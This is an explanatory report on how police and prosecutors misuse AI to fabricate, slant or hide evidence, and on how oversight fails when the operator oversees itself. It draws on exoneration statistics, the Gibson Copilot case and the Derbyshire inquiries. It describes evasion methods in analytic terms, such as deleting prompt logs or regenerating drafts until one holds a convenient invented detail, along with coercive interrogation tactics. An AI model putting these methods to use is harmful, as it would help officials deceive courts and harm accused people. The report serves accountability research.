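# Safeguards against misuse of AI by the police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies that oversee it

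## Why ordinary oversight fails when the overseer is the abuser

Police forces, prosecution services and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces against photographs, transcribe and summarise interviews, search seized phones and draft reports. The output can determine whom the police arrest and what evidence a court hears. Oversight of these systems is mostly designed to catch honest errors, such as a wrong match, a biased prediction or a summary that includes something nobody said. It relies on the agency that runs the system to look for and correct such errors, but that agency may benefit from the wrong result. A police force under pressure to solve a murder may care more about getting a confession than about whether it is true, and a prosecutor with a weak case may prefer that the defence never sees a particular file. Safeguards against this kind of abuse existed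 before AI and include rules for interviewing suspects, records that nobody can secretly alter, independent forensic laboratories, outside audits and the power of courts to exclude evidence.

In this report, the *operator* is the public body that runs an AI system in its own work, such as a police force. The *supplier* is the company that makes the system or provides it to the operator. An *overseer* is whoever is responsible for checking the operator's use of the system. An overseer is *internal* if it answers to the operator, as a force's own standards department does, and *external* if it does not, as with a court. Problems begin when the operator is its own main overseer, which is often the case.

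### The usual checks

Five parties normally check an AI system in public use. The supplier tests it before sale on material the supplier chooses, and those tests cannot show what a detective will later feed into it. If the system runs on the operator's own computers, the supplier may not see any of its use. The operator writes the rules of use, trains its staff and looks into complaints. A human reviewer, usually an officer or analyst employed by the operator, reads the output before anyone relies on it. This review catches an invented sentence if the reviewer wants to catch it, but an officer who asked for a slanted summary will approve it. An internal ethics group advises on the projects the operator chooses to bring to it. An outside regulator often works from documents and logs that the operator hands over.

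The operator's own rules, the human reviewer and the ethics group therefore all depend on the operator being honest. The supplier and the regulator also depend on this in part, because the supplier needs truthful inputs from the operator and the regulator needs truthful files.

### Fabrication, coercion and concealment

The abuses fall into three categories, and wrongful convictions in the United States include examples of each. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, lists every known case since 1989 in which officials cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerged. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley, Roll and colleagues, 2021), first released in September 2020, is the registry's main study of official misconduct. A researcher at the registry later filed the full text with a Florida court (Weinstock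 Paredes, *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes*, 2023).

*Fabrication* means making false evidence, or altering true evidence so that it seems to show more than it does. In Chicago, Sergeant Ronald Watts and fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on people. The discovery has led to more than 200 exonerations, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In a rape and murder case, Joyce Gilchrist, a chemist in the Oklahoma City police laboratory, told the jury that FBI DNA tests were "inconclusive", although she knew they had found none of the defendant's DNA on the samples.

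*Coercion* is pressure or deception that makes a person say what the questioner wants. It can make innocent suspects confess and witnesses give false testimony. In Cleveland in 1975, 12-year-old Eddie Vernon falsely claimed to have seen a murder. He later testified that when he tried to take the story back before trial, the police threatened to arrest his parents for perjury. He repeated the story at trial, and three innocent men were sentenced to death.

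*Concealment* means denying the defence or the court material that would help the accused. It breaches the prosecution's duty of *disclosure*, which is to give the defence relevant material, including material that weakens the prosecution's own case. Before John Thompson's 1985 robbery trial in New Orleans, prosecutors sent a stain of the robber's blood for testing, and the result excluded Thompson. They hid the result and removed the stained cloth from the police property room. Thompson was convicted, and the prosecution used that conviction against him at a separate murder trial, after which he was sentenced to death. In 1999, a month before he was due to be executed, an investigator found the test result. A second jury later acquitted him of the murder.

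### Why officials do it

Few of these officials seem to have set out to convict someone they thought innocent. Gross and colleagues think police and prosecutors far more often cheat to convict people they believe are guilty. Their leading example is Ken Anderson, a Texas district attorney who prosecuted Michael Morton in 1987 for killing his wife. Anderson withheld evidence that neighbours had seen a stranger near the house, that someone had tried to use the dead woman's credit card, and that the couple's three-year-old son had described "a monster" attacking his mother while his father was away. Morton spent 24 years in prison before DNA identified the killer, who had by then killed another woman. Their best guess is that Anderson thought Morton was guilty and routinely hid inconvenient evidence because it made winning easier and nobody had ever stopped him.

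Rewards and workload also discourage police from questioning evidence that helps them close cases. Gilchrist's results earned her a commendation from the district attorney, early promotion and a police department award as civilian employee of the year. Some detectives later said they had thought her results were too good to be true, but they used them anyway. In New York, officers investigating a shooting in 1990 took a handcuffed suspect, Luis Rojas, back to the scene for witnesses to look at. They then put him, dishevelled after a night in custody, in a line-up with freshly groomed police cadets. They never interviewed a Port Authority police sergeant who could have given him an alibi. New York had more than 2,000 homicides in 1992, the year Rojas was convicted, and a quick identification let officers close a case. A department can create this pressure just by promoting whoever clears the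 most cases, and formal conviction targets would add to it.

Officials also protect themselves and one another. In 26% of the exonerations in the study, someone had concealed evidence of other official misconduct. In about 1%, officers had falsely accused the defendant of assaulting them, usually to hide their own violence.

Police and prosecutors can face political pressure from above. After a ten-year-old girl was raped and murdered in Illinois in 1983, investigators publicly failed to solve the case for thirteen months. Prosecutors then indicted three men less than two weeks before the local prosecutor stood for re-election. Two of the men were sentenced to death, and the case collapsed ten years later when an officer admitted giving false testimony. A direct political order is even harder to check, because those who would have to punish the abuse are the ones who ordered it.

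### The operator's case for internal control

Operators have a serious argument for overseeing their own use of AI. Someone who knows how a murder investigation runs and how the software normally behaves will spot an odd edit sooner than a visiting inspector. A supervisor can correct an officer the same day. Files may also name informants or reveal surveillance methods, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

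The evidence partly supports them, most clearly on speed. In cases with misconduct, exoneration comes on average about eleven years after conviction, and by then the officials may have repeated the misconduct many times or retired. Gross and colleagues conclude that prompt, mild sanctions from an employer, such as a reprimand for a badly run line-up, probably change behaviour more than severe punishment a decade later. Many local police forces also began recording interrogations before their states required it. Internal control works where the abuse hurts the employer or where management wants the work done properly.

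Supervision works less well further up the hierarchy. In one study of exonerations, police had committed misconduct in 20% of federal cases, against 36% of state cases. The study suggests that better resources, fuller records and closer supervision, often by prosecutors who lead the investigation, may explain the difference. Yet prosecutors had committed misconduct in 52% of the federal cases, against 29% of the state cases. The comparison is rough, because federal exonerations are few and lean heavily towards white-collar crime, but it fits the expectation that supervision restrains the people below the supervisor.

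Agencies also have reasons to avoid finding fault. Discipline can damage morale, strain relations with other agencies and embarrass the leadership, and superiors may have approved of the conduct. Confidentiality is a reason to vet an outside overseer and control where the files go, but it does not justify having no outside overseer.

### A model of deterrence

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the operator controls. It follows the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the punishment and the likelihood of suffering it. Let B be the benefit of an abuse to the official, S the sanction if it comes to light, and p the *chance of detection* for a single act. For someone who weighs only these, abuse pays when

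B > p × S.

Detection takes several steps, so p is itself a product:

p = r × k × v × a.

Here r is the probability that the act leaves a record. For an AI system, the obvious record is a *prompt log*, which stores what a user asked and what the system answered. k is the probability that the record survives, v is the probability that an outsider sees the surviving record and recognises the abuse, and a is the probability that someone then acts on it. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so k, for example, applies only to acts that left a record.

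Each step has failed in real cases. Officers who invented confessions mostly claimed that the suspect had confessed aloud while nothing was being recorded, which makes r close to zero. The New Orleans prosecutors lost or destroyed the stained cloth, a failure of k. In a Texas murder trial in 1995, the prosecutor said that the victim had three bullet wounds, although the autopsy had found two. An outsider, the defence lawyer, had access to the autopsy report but did not use it to challenge the statement.

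A well-documented failure of ordinary oversight occurred in Chicago, where Jon Burge, a police commander, ran a programme of torturing suspects. In February 1982 the medical director of the county jail hospital wrote to the police superintendent about a prisoner with burns and bruises who reported electric shocks, and asked for a thorough investigation. The superintendent passed the letter to the chief prosecutor, Richard M. Daley, and said he would take no steps until Daley replied. Nothing came of the letter, and Daley's office went on using confessions that Burge had obtained by torture.

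With B = 1 and S = 5, an abuse stops paying once p exceeds 0.2. The table works through four situations.

| Situation | r | k | v | a | p | p × S | Does abuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps are reliable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 3.28 | No |
| The operator can delete records | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.36 | Yes |
| The operator can delete records, and every other step is perfect | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes |
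| All four steps are middling | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.89 | Yes |

The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI system in police use. But whatever their values, the probabilities are multiplied, so the product can never exceed the smallest one. Perfect logging, observant outsiders and a determined prosecutor therefore cannot make up for an operator that deletes nine records in ten. For the same reason, four fairly good safeguards do not combine into a good one. Heavier punishment could compensate in principle, but in the second row S would have to rise from 5 to nearly 14 before abuse was no longer worthwhile.

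An obvious weakness of the model is that officials who are sure they are right may not calculate at all, and Anderson probably did not. Threats of punishment may also not deter people who see colleagues getting away with the same conduct. The Chicago police fired Burge in 1993, but Gross and colleagues link another Chicago detective, Reynaldo Guevara, to 14 murder exonerations, 12 of them for convictions that came after Burge was fired. Still, p matters even for an official whom nothing deters, because a court can't undo the harm until someone discovers the false statement or hidden file.

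### How often misconduct comes to light

In its latest annual report, which covers 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations found official misconduct in 70 exonerations, or 72% (quoted in Levy, 2026, *National Registry*). It had counted 97 exonerations in total as of 6 April 2026 (quoted in The Charles Smith Blog, 2026, *National Registry of Exonerations*). For 2024, the registry had at first counted misconduct in 104 of 147 exonerations. Most of these cases involved more than one kind of misconduct, so the columns below add up to more than the number of cases.

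| Type of misconduct | 2025 (70 cases) | 2024 (104 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose evidence favourable to the defence | 55 | 95 |
| Witness tampering | 42 | 43 |
| Perjury by an official | 30 | 39 |
| Misconduct in interrogations | 11 | 9 |
| Knowing use or toleration of perjured testimony | 10 | 11 |
| Dishonesty by prosecutors in court | 7 | 8 |
| Forensic misconduct | 2 | 5 |

Concealment was the most common form of misconduct in both years, as it was in the 2020 study. Among the first 2,400 exonerations on the list, Gross and colleagues found that misconduct had contributed to the conviction in 54%, and that officials had concealed favourable evidence in 44%. Police committed misconduct in 35% of the exonerations, prosecutors in 30%, forensic analysts in 3% and child welfare workers in 2%. Police did most of the witness tampering, fabrication and abusive interrogation, while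 prosecutors did most of the concealing. A safeguard that covers only police use of an AI system would therefore miss a large share of the most common abuse.

Punishment was rare. Gross and colleagues know of some discipline in 17% of the exonerations with misconduct. The rate was 4% for prosecutors, 19% for police and 47% for forensic analysts. Only two prosecutors received criminal convictions, and they spent five days in jail between them. The police figure overstates how widely officers were disciplined. Of the 160 exonerations with police discipline, 127 involved criminal convictions of officers, and just three convicted men, Burge, Watts and one of Watts's subordinates, account for 85 of those. In murder cases the police rate was 7%. The true rates are somewhat higher, since many states keep police disciplinary records secret and some union contracts require departments to erase them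 after two years or less.

These figures suggest that a is often the weakest factor in the model. Suppose every abuse by a prosecutor left a lasting record that outsiders saw and understood, and discipline followed in 4% of cases. The sanction would then have to be more than 25 times the benefit to deter a calculating prosecutor. This estimate is rough, because the 4% comes from exonerations, not from all abuses.

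Exonerations cannot give a rate for criminal cases in general because they are a sample skewed in several ways. At least 95% of American convictions rest on guilty pleas, which leave little record, but 80% of the exonerations followed a trial. Investigators also concentrate on the gravest cases. By one estimate in the study, a murder conviction without a death sentence is 37 times as likely to end in exoneration as a robbery conviction. The hidden blood test in Thompson's case was discovered because his death sentence made his lawyers search everything.

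Misconduct itself affects who gets onto the list of exonerations. In many murder cases a prisoner must uncover misconduct just to obtain a hearing, which raises its share among exonerations. In other cases nobody looks for it. In Houston, 149 people who had pleaded guilty to drug possession were cleared when laboratory tests found no illegal drugs in the seized material. The registry recorded no police misconduct in those cases, but after the tests nobody had a reason to ask whether the officers had lied. The registry also leaves out abuse that did not produce a conviction and the torture of suspects who turned out to be guilty. Samuel Gross, the study's lead author, said in the UCI School of Social Ecology's *Government misconduct cause of most wrongful convictions* that the great majority of wrongful convictions never come to light.

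Trends are just as hard to interpret. The 2025 total is the lowest in any of the registry's annual reports since 2013, but late discoveries will raise it, as they raised the 2024 total from 147 to 158. Many of the convictions also date from decades ago; one man whom prosecutors cleared in 2025 had gone to prison in 1976. Gross and colleagues consider only a few changes too large to be explained by the delay between conviction and exoneration. Forensic fraud appeared in 5% of exonerations from convictions up to 2002 and 0.4% of those from later convictions. Between the same periods, misconduct in interrogations fell from 15% to 6% of murder exonerations, while federal white-collar exonerations with misconduct rose from 10 to 20.

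The sample also includes only abuses that left a trace someone later found, in a file, a stored exhibit or a witness's memory. An operator that can erase its prompt logs would therefore have fewer known cases of abuse, even if its conduct had not improved.

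## How AI is used to fabricate or slant evidence

Police and prosecutors can misuse AI to produce evidence in three main ways. They can have a chatbot slant a true account against the accused. They can use AI to make a false document, image or recording. Or they can press the company behind a tool, or one of its analysts, for the result they want. The clearest court ruling so far concerns slanting, and it stands out because the judges knew what the officer had typed.

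### *R v Gibson*

Jerome Gibson received 44 months in prison after pleading guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, by the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026), describes how a police officer prepared the victim personal statement in Gibson's case. In England and Wales, such a statement tells the sentencing court how the crime affected the victim. It can affect the length of the sentence, because judges follow guidelines that sort offences partly by the harm done and generally set longer sentences for greater harm.

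The officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He wanted it to focus on the knife offence, to cover the abuse as a whole, and to be written "so that it meets the higher harm category for sentencing". He then quoted from the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was the highest sentence and a text that would "make a judge or reader weep".

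The prosecution relied on the resulting statement at the sentencing hearing. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge seems to have thought so too, and took only a few facts from it: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview.

Gibson sought permission to appeal against his sentence, partly because an officer had used AI to prepare the statement. In its judgment of 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and wrote that no officer "should ever prepare a witness statement of any kind in this way". It still rejected this ground of appeal. The facts the judge had used were genuine, so the court held that the statement had not increased the sentence. By then the officer was off frontline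 duties and under investigation over this and other cases.

The court reached this outcome because it had to decide only whether the statement had made Gibson's sentence too long; punishing the officer was a matter for others. But the result depended on the judge noticing the style, and the officer had made that easy by asking for tears. If he had asked for a restrained statement in the victim's own voice that settled every ambiguity against Gibson, a judge would have had much less reason to be wary.

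The prompts also show that the officer meant to slant the statement, because he named the sentencing category he wanted and asked Copilot for a text that would reach it. The statement alone could not have shown this. Victims of violence often speak with emotion, so he could have said that he had only asked Copilot to tidy up a transcript.

Dolan and Hill do not explain how the prompts came to light, although Gibson's side evidently knew about the use of AI by the time he sought permission to appeal. In another recent English case, an examination of a complainant's phone revealed that the complainant had used AI. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* reports that the trial judge stopped the case, and that the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and ordered a retrial. That record was on a private phone, but a police officer's prompts may exist only on systems that the force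 controls. So although *Gibson* is good evidence that prompts can prove intent, it does not show how often anyone outside a force will see them.

### Slanted statements before AI

Officers have long written statements for other people. Milne and colleagues (2022) report that the most common way to formalise a witness's account worldwide is for an officer to write up an interview. English law allows this. Dolan and Hill note that witnesses need not draft their own statements and that lawyers may help. But the statement must keep to facts and reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read it or hear it read, then sign it as true.

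Police accounts of what witnesses said can be inaccurate even without AI. The Law Gazette reported that a researcher named McLean compared 16 taped conversations between police and witnesses with the statements officers wrote from them. On average, a statement left out 14 pieces of information the witness had given, and the number of edited items ranged from 4 to 38. In four cases, the officer wrote down a fact that directly contradicted the witness. The sample is tiny, and the figures don't distinguish carelessness from intent. Still, they provide a useful baseline, because an AI summary with several omissions may be no worse than what officers wrote themselves.

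With AI, even an officer who writes poorly can produce a polished, moving and deliberately slanted statement in seconds, and can do so in every case. But he usually has to tell the chatbot what slant he wants, which he would never have to put into words if he wrote the statement himself. If the prompt log survives, it preserves those instructions. In the deterrence model, AI lowers the effort an abuse takes but can raise r, the probability that it leaves a record.

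Dolan and Hill suggest that the declaration of truth on a witness statement could also require the person signing to state whether AI wrote it. This would help against witnesses who use chatbots themselves. It would help less in a case like *Gibson*, where the officer wrote the prompts, because a victim asked to sign a statement may not know how the police produced it.

### The Derbyshire investigations

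A criminal investigation in Derbyshire, England, may involve more serious conduct, but so far the allegations are unproven. In June 2026 Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that Derbyshire Constabulary had taken an officer off frontline duties. The force said it was investigating an allegation of perverting the course of justice, after an officer's alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". That wording could cover anything from a slanted summary to an invented witness. Feedbagel's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence* includes a description of the case as the first known of its kind in UK criminal justice.

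The more detailed claims come from unnamed sources. According to Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence*, they allege that the officer, a detective who had worked on several rape investigations, used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and told it to maximise the impact of the statements and produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he believed were justified. If so, he resembles the Texas prosecutor Ken Anderson, who probably thought the man he convicted was guilty.

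The alleged case summaries would matter at least as much as the victim statements. The defence can object to a victim statement when it is heard in open court, but a summary goes to a prosecutor who is deciding whether to charge someone and may never compare it with the interviews it is based on.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, is reviewing an undisclosed number of rape convictions and has contacted defence lawyers and courts. In late August the investigation was still under way and nobody had been charged, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an article in Police Professional by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne.

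Such reviews depend largely on the authorities' willingness to carry them out. Researchers at the University of York (2026) and the charity APPEAL found that at least 64 serving or former police officers went to prison between 2023 and 2026. Yet no law requires the authorities to re-examine earlier convictions in which those officers played a key role.

TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October on a second Derbyshire inquiry, in which the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, was investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information into it. The IOPC had made no finding. An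 unsigned summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, says this is a different officer from the one accused of creating evidence, but that summary is a weak source.

Derbyshire police deserve some credit for voluntarily referring the matter to the IOPC on 23 June, after their own review of the detective's AI use. Operators say this kind of internal control works. But the force had approved Copilot in May 2025 on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data, and the IOPC is examining use from that month until June 2026. If the allegations are true, the condition did not prevent the misuse.

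The allegations about victim statements closely resemble the facts of *Gibson*. In both, an officer is said to have asked a chatbot for maximum impact and is under investigation over several cases. It is unclear whether the same officer is involved in both, because Dolan and Hill do not name the force in *Gibson* and none of the reports on Derbyshire connects the two.

### Telling an error from a fabrication

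AI can also put false claims into a police file without anyone intending it. In 2025, West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attending that November's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Copilot's output referred to disorder at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. As Feedbagel notes, that match never took place, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later retired.

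Guildford first told members of Parliament that the false match in his force's report came from a Google search. Although he headed the force and had access to its staff and files, he learned only later that an officer had used Copilot, and he corrected his account in a letter in January 2026.

Prosecutors have made similar mistakes. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition appeal in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited court decisions that AI had made up. The CPS told the judge that the incident was isolated and not a deliberate attempt to mislead, and blamed its staff for failing to check the citations. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists without seeing the prompt log. A made-up remark by a witness is harder to catch, because the only way to check it may be a recording that the police hold.

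A false sentence looks the same whether the software produced it by accident or an officer told the software to write it. A language model writes by predicting likely text from its training and the material it is given. It does not automatically mark which words came from the transcript, which came from the user's instructions and which it made up. The table gives four ways the sentence "He told me he would come back with a knife" could have got into a statement.

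| Origin | What the witness said in the interview | What the officer asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | He said he would be back with a knife | A neutral summary |
| Slant | He said he would be back; elsewhere, she mentioned that he owned a knife | The strongest possible statement |
| AI error | Nothing about his coming back | A neutral summary |
| Ordered invention | Nothing about his coming back | A threat to return with a knife |

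A recording of the interview is enough to show that the last two versions are false, but an investigator needs the prompt to tell which of them is a mistake. Asking the chatbot why it wrote the sentence cannot replace the prompt because, as Thorne warns in Police Professional, the explanation may be generated text and not a record of what happened.

Real cases can be less clear-cut than the table. An officer who asks AI for the strongest possible statement may get one containing an invented threat that he did not notice and would have removed. He intended the slant but not the false fact. The Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Gibson*, where it had to satisfy itself that AI had not invented the facts the judge used.

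An officer could also slant a report without writing an incriminating prompt. If one in ten summaries written from a neutral prompt contains an invented detail that hurts the accused, an officer who requests ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one such detail (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and can keep that draft and discard the rest. Only a record of all ten drafts would expose the officer, so it matters whether products such as Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, keep their drafts.

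Convenient AI errors may survive for the same reasons as deliberate lies, because an organisation can fail to check a false fact that helps it without having ordered anyone to invent it. TechSpot describes an AI-written report in Utah which stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A human caught the error before anyone submitted the report. The false football match, by contrast, was plausible and supported a ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the West Midlands decision and found that confirmation bias had influenced the force.

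In August 2026 Alex Murray, the head of the national centre Police.AI, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. The pause should reduce honest errors, but it will have less effect on an officer willing to break the rule and say he wrote the text himself.

### False images and recordings

Current tools can also generate photographs, audio or video of events that never happened. The public examples from justice systems are mostly milder. In July 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted a picture of seized drugs on Facebook and at first denied that AI had altered it. It then apologised and explained that an officer had used an app to add the department's badge to the photograph, and that the app had changed the packaging and other details without anyone noticing. The picture was posted for publicity and was not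 a court exhibit, but the original photograph showed real evidence.

An Arizona judge relied on an AI-generated video of a dead man at a sentencing hearing. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and Pelkey's sister played the video, in which a likeness of her brother spoke to the court. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* says that the family made it to give him a voice, and that it was believed to be a first for American courts. The likeness said at the start that it was "recreated through AI", and it told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

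On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence of ten and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the panel found the video unreliable and concluded that the judge had relied on it. The conviction stands, and the defendant will be resentenced at another hearing. The ruling came eight days after the one in *Gibson*, and the different results are consistent because only the English judge had set the AI's rhetoric aside.

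The judge knew that the Pelkey video was artificial and relied on it anyway, which suggests that labelling a video as AI-generated may not stop it from influencing a court. Pelkey's family deceived nobody, and the video is not fabrication in the sense used here. A covert fake would probably have at least as much influence, and the defence would have no obvious reason to challenge it. If the police used such a fake only to frighten a suspect into confessing, it might never reach a courtroom.

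The same case includes an older kind of misconduct. A court set aside the first jury's guilty verdicts against Horcasitas after finding that prosecutors had withheld text messages from the victim's phone, which led to a second trial.

### Pressure on suppliers and their analysts

Some evidence comes from companies whose software or staff turn raw data into findings. An officer who dislikes a finding can ask the company to review it, and a company that depends on police contracts has an incentive to produce the finding the officer wants. Two products sold to American police have led to disputes over such reviews.

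ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones used to detect gunfire. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, uses software to classify loud noises, and an employee reviews the result. In 2016, police in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons in the back and charged him with firing at them first. The Associated Press described the case in August 2021. The software had attributed the sounds to helicopter rotors. After the police contacted the company, an analyst found four gunshots, the same number that the police had fired. The police then asked for a search for further shots, and a ShotSpotter employee, Paul Greene, found a fifth, which supported the claim that Simmons had fired. The jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder, and the judge overturned his conviction for possessing a gun because the ShotSpotter evidence was unreliable.

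Another dispute concerned Michael Williams, who spent almost a year in jail in Chicago on a murder charge before prosecutors dropped it in 2021 for lack of evidence. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that ShotSpotter's software had first classified the noise as a firework, that an employee had changed this to a gunshot, and that months later the company had given a different location, near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. ShotSpotter replied that human review was a normal part of its service, that the location had never really changed and that it did not alter evidence to suit the police. It sued Vice for defamation, and a Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022, though the dismissal does not establish that the company changed anything at the police's request.

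The company has a point about reclassification. Software confuses fireworks with gunfire, and a reviewer who corrects the error before the police have a suspect is doing what the customer pays for. When the change was made and what the reviewer knew matter more than the change itself. Rochester is more worrying because the police had shot a man, needed evidence that he had fired, and asked the company to search again. A fair procedure would give the audio to an analyst who did not know how many shots the police hoped to find.

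The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold Cybercheck to American police as software that searches online data and reports whether a person's devices were near a crime scene, but outsiders cannot see how the company reaches a result. In October 2024, *Wired* reported on the case of Phillip Mendoza, who was accused of a killing in Akron, Ohio. His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, found two Cybercheck reports that were identical, including the stated accuracy, except that they placed Mendoza at the scene on different dates in August 2020. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that Cybercheck is more than 90% accurate and has resisted defence demands for its source code, saying it is proprietary.

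The two reports do not prove that the police asked for a different date, and a clerical error could explain one of them. But if the same data can support a finding for either date, the accuracy figure means little. Without the code and the underlying data, the defence cannot tell whether a mistake was corrected or a result was made to fit the charge.

### How a false report affects honest readers

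A slanted or false report can also influence colleagues and witnesses who act in good faith. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested this with 432 participants in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026). Everyone first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, some read an accurate AI-generated police report on it, while others read one containing misinformation. They all then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

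The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially in those who identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards, actively monitoring the report for errors and watching body-camera footage of the incident, were both largely effective at reducing the harm.

This is encouraging for a force that wants accurate reports. But the susceptibility of people who identify with the police is a problem, because other officers usually review police reports. An officer who rereads a false report before testifying may come to remember events as the report describes them and sincerely repeat the false account, and cross-examination is poorly suited to exposing sincere errors.

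A dishonest operator can also undermine both safeguards. Footage helps only if a camera was running and the reader can see the recording. Looking for errors works best against false facts, and a statement like the one in *Gibson* may contain very few. A reader who checked that statement line by line against the interview would have found the balaclava and the fear of death in both.

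## How interrogation produces false confessions, and what AI adds

Police can also get false evidence from suspects, in the form of false confessions. Confessions carry great weight in court, even when the questioning was plainly abusive. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 132 experienced judges read a case summary. Most of the judges whose summary included a high-pressure confession recognised that it was coerced, but this group still found the defendant guilty more often than judges whose summary included no confession. In the National Registry of Exonerations, 13% of the wrongly convicted had confessed, including 23% of those convicted of homicide.

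Some people confess falsely without any pressure, often to protect the real offender. Others know they are innocent but confess to make the questioning stop. A few come to believe they committed the crime and may even "remember" doing it.

### From suspicion to confession

In *accusatorial interrogation*, officers presume guilt and try to get a confession. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s and his company still teaches. It begins with an interview in which the officer judges, partly from posture and eye contact, whether the suspect is lying. In experiments, people who try to spot lies are right only about 54% of the time, and training helps little.

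A wrong judgement at this stage affects what follows. In one experiment, questioners who had been led to presume guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder, which made the suspects sound defensive. Observers who later heard the tapes tended to judge these suspects guilty, including the innocent ones.

The officer isolates the suspect for questioning, usually in a small, bare room. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, but among 47 proven false confessions where the length of the interrogation was known, the average was 16.3 hours. Exhaustion makes people more compliant. In an experiment, participants kept awake overnight were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning.

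The officer then accuses the suspect outright, interrupts denials and says that the evidence is overwhelming. In the United States, the officer may tell or show the suspect that there is incriminating evidence when there is none, which is called a *false-evidence ploy*. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. After he had denied attacking them for hours, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. In fact, his father never regained consciousness. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and was exonerated 18 years later.

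After making denial seem hopeless, the officer makes the consequences of confessing seem less serious. He may suggest that the victim provoked the attack, or ask whether the suspect is a cold-blooded killer or had an accident, without offering innocence as an option. Psychologists call this *minimisation*. American courts generally reject confessions obtained by explicit promises of leniency, but minimisation can imply the same promise. People who read an interrogation transcript in which the detective blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence, much as if he had promised one.

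Innocence can make people less careful. In a mock-theft experiment, 81% of innocent participants waived their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they waived them because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Some innocent suspects sign confessions because they expect the evidence to clear them later.

An admission alone may not convince a jury, so the officer asks for a full account. An innocent suspect doesn't know the details and often learns them from the police, through leading questions, crime-scene photographs or a visit to the scene. In 1964, after 26 hours of unrecorded questioning, New York detectives obtained a 61-page confession from George Whitmore to crimes including the murders of two women. It contained accurate details that the public did not know. Whitmore had been in New Jersey on the day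 of those murders, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television.

In *The Substance of False Confessions* and later work, the law professor Brandon Garrett found that 62 of 66 false confessions contained accurate facts that had not been public. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, which Garrett directs, now lists 455 DNA exonerations in the United States. More than 100 involved false confessions, nearly all of which included details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known.

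Police sometimes feed facts to a suspect without realizing it. The retired detective James Trainum watched the recording of an interrogation years after the suspect had confessed to him, and discovered that he had shown her evidence and disclosed details that she then repeated. He had been too sure of her guilt to notice. The written confession would look the same if he had done it deliberately. In either case, the confession can influence other evidence, including the conclusions of forensic examiners who know about it.

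### The first laboratory test

Researchers cannot tell from real cases how much a particular tactic contributed to a confession. *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, published by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel in 1996, was the first laboratory demonstration that false evidence can lead innocent people to confess. They asked 79 students to type characters that someone read aloud, either slowly or quickly, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The researchers had programmed it to crash anyway. An experimenter then accused the students of pressing the key. All of them were innocent and at first denied it, and the experimenter asked them to sign a confession.

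In some sessions, an assistant posing as another participant said she had seen the student press the key. This raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%. The share ranged from 35% of students who had typed slowly and faced no witness to all of those who had typed quickly and heard the false witness. Some also came to believe they had pressed the key, and a few invented details of how it happened.

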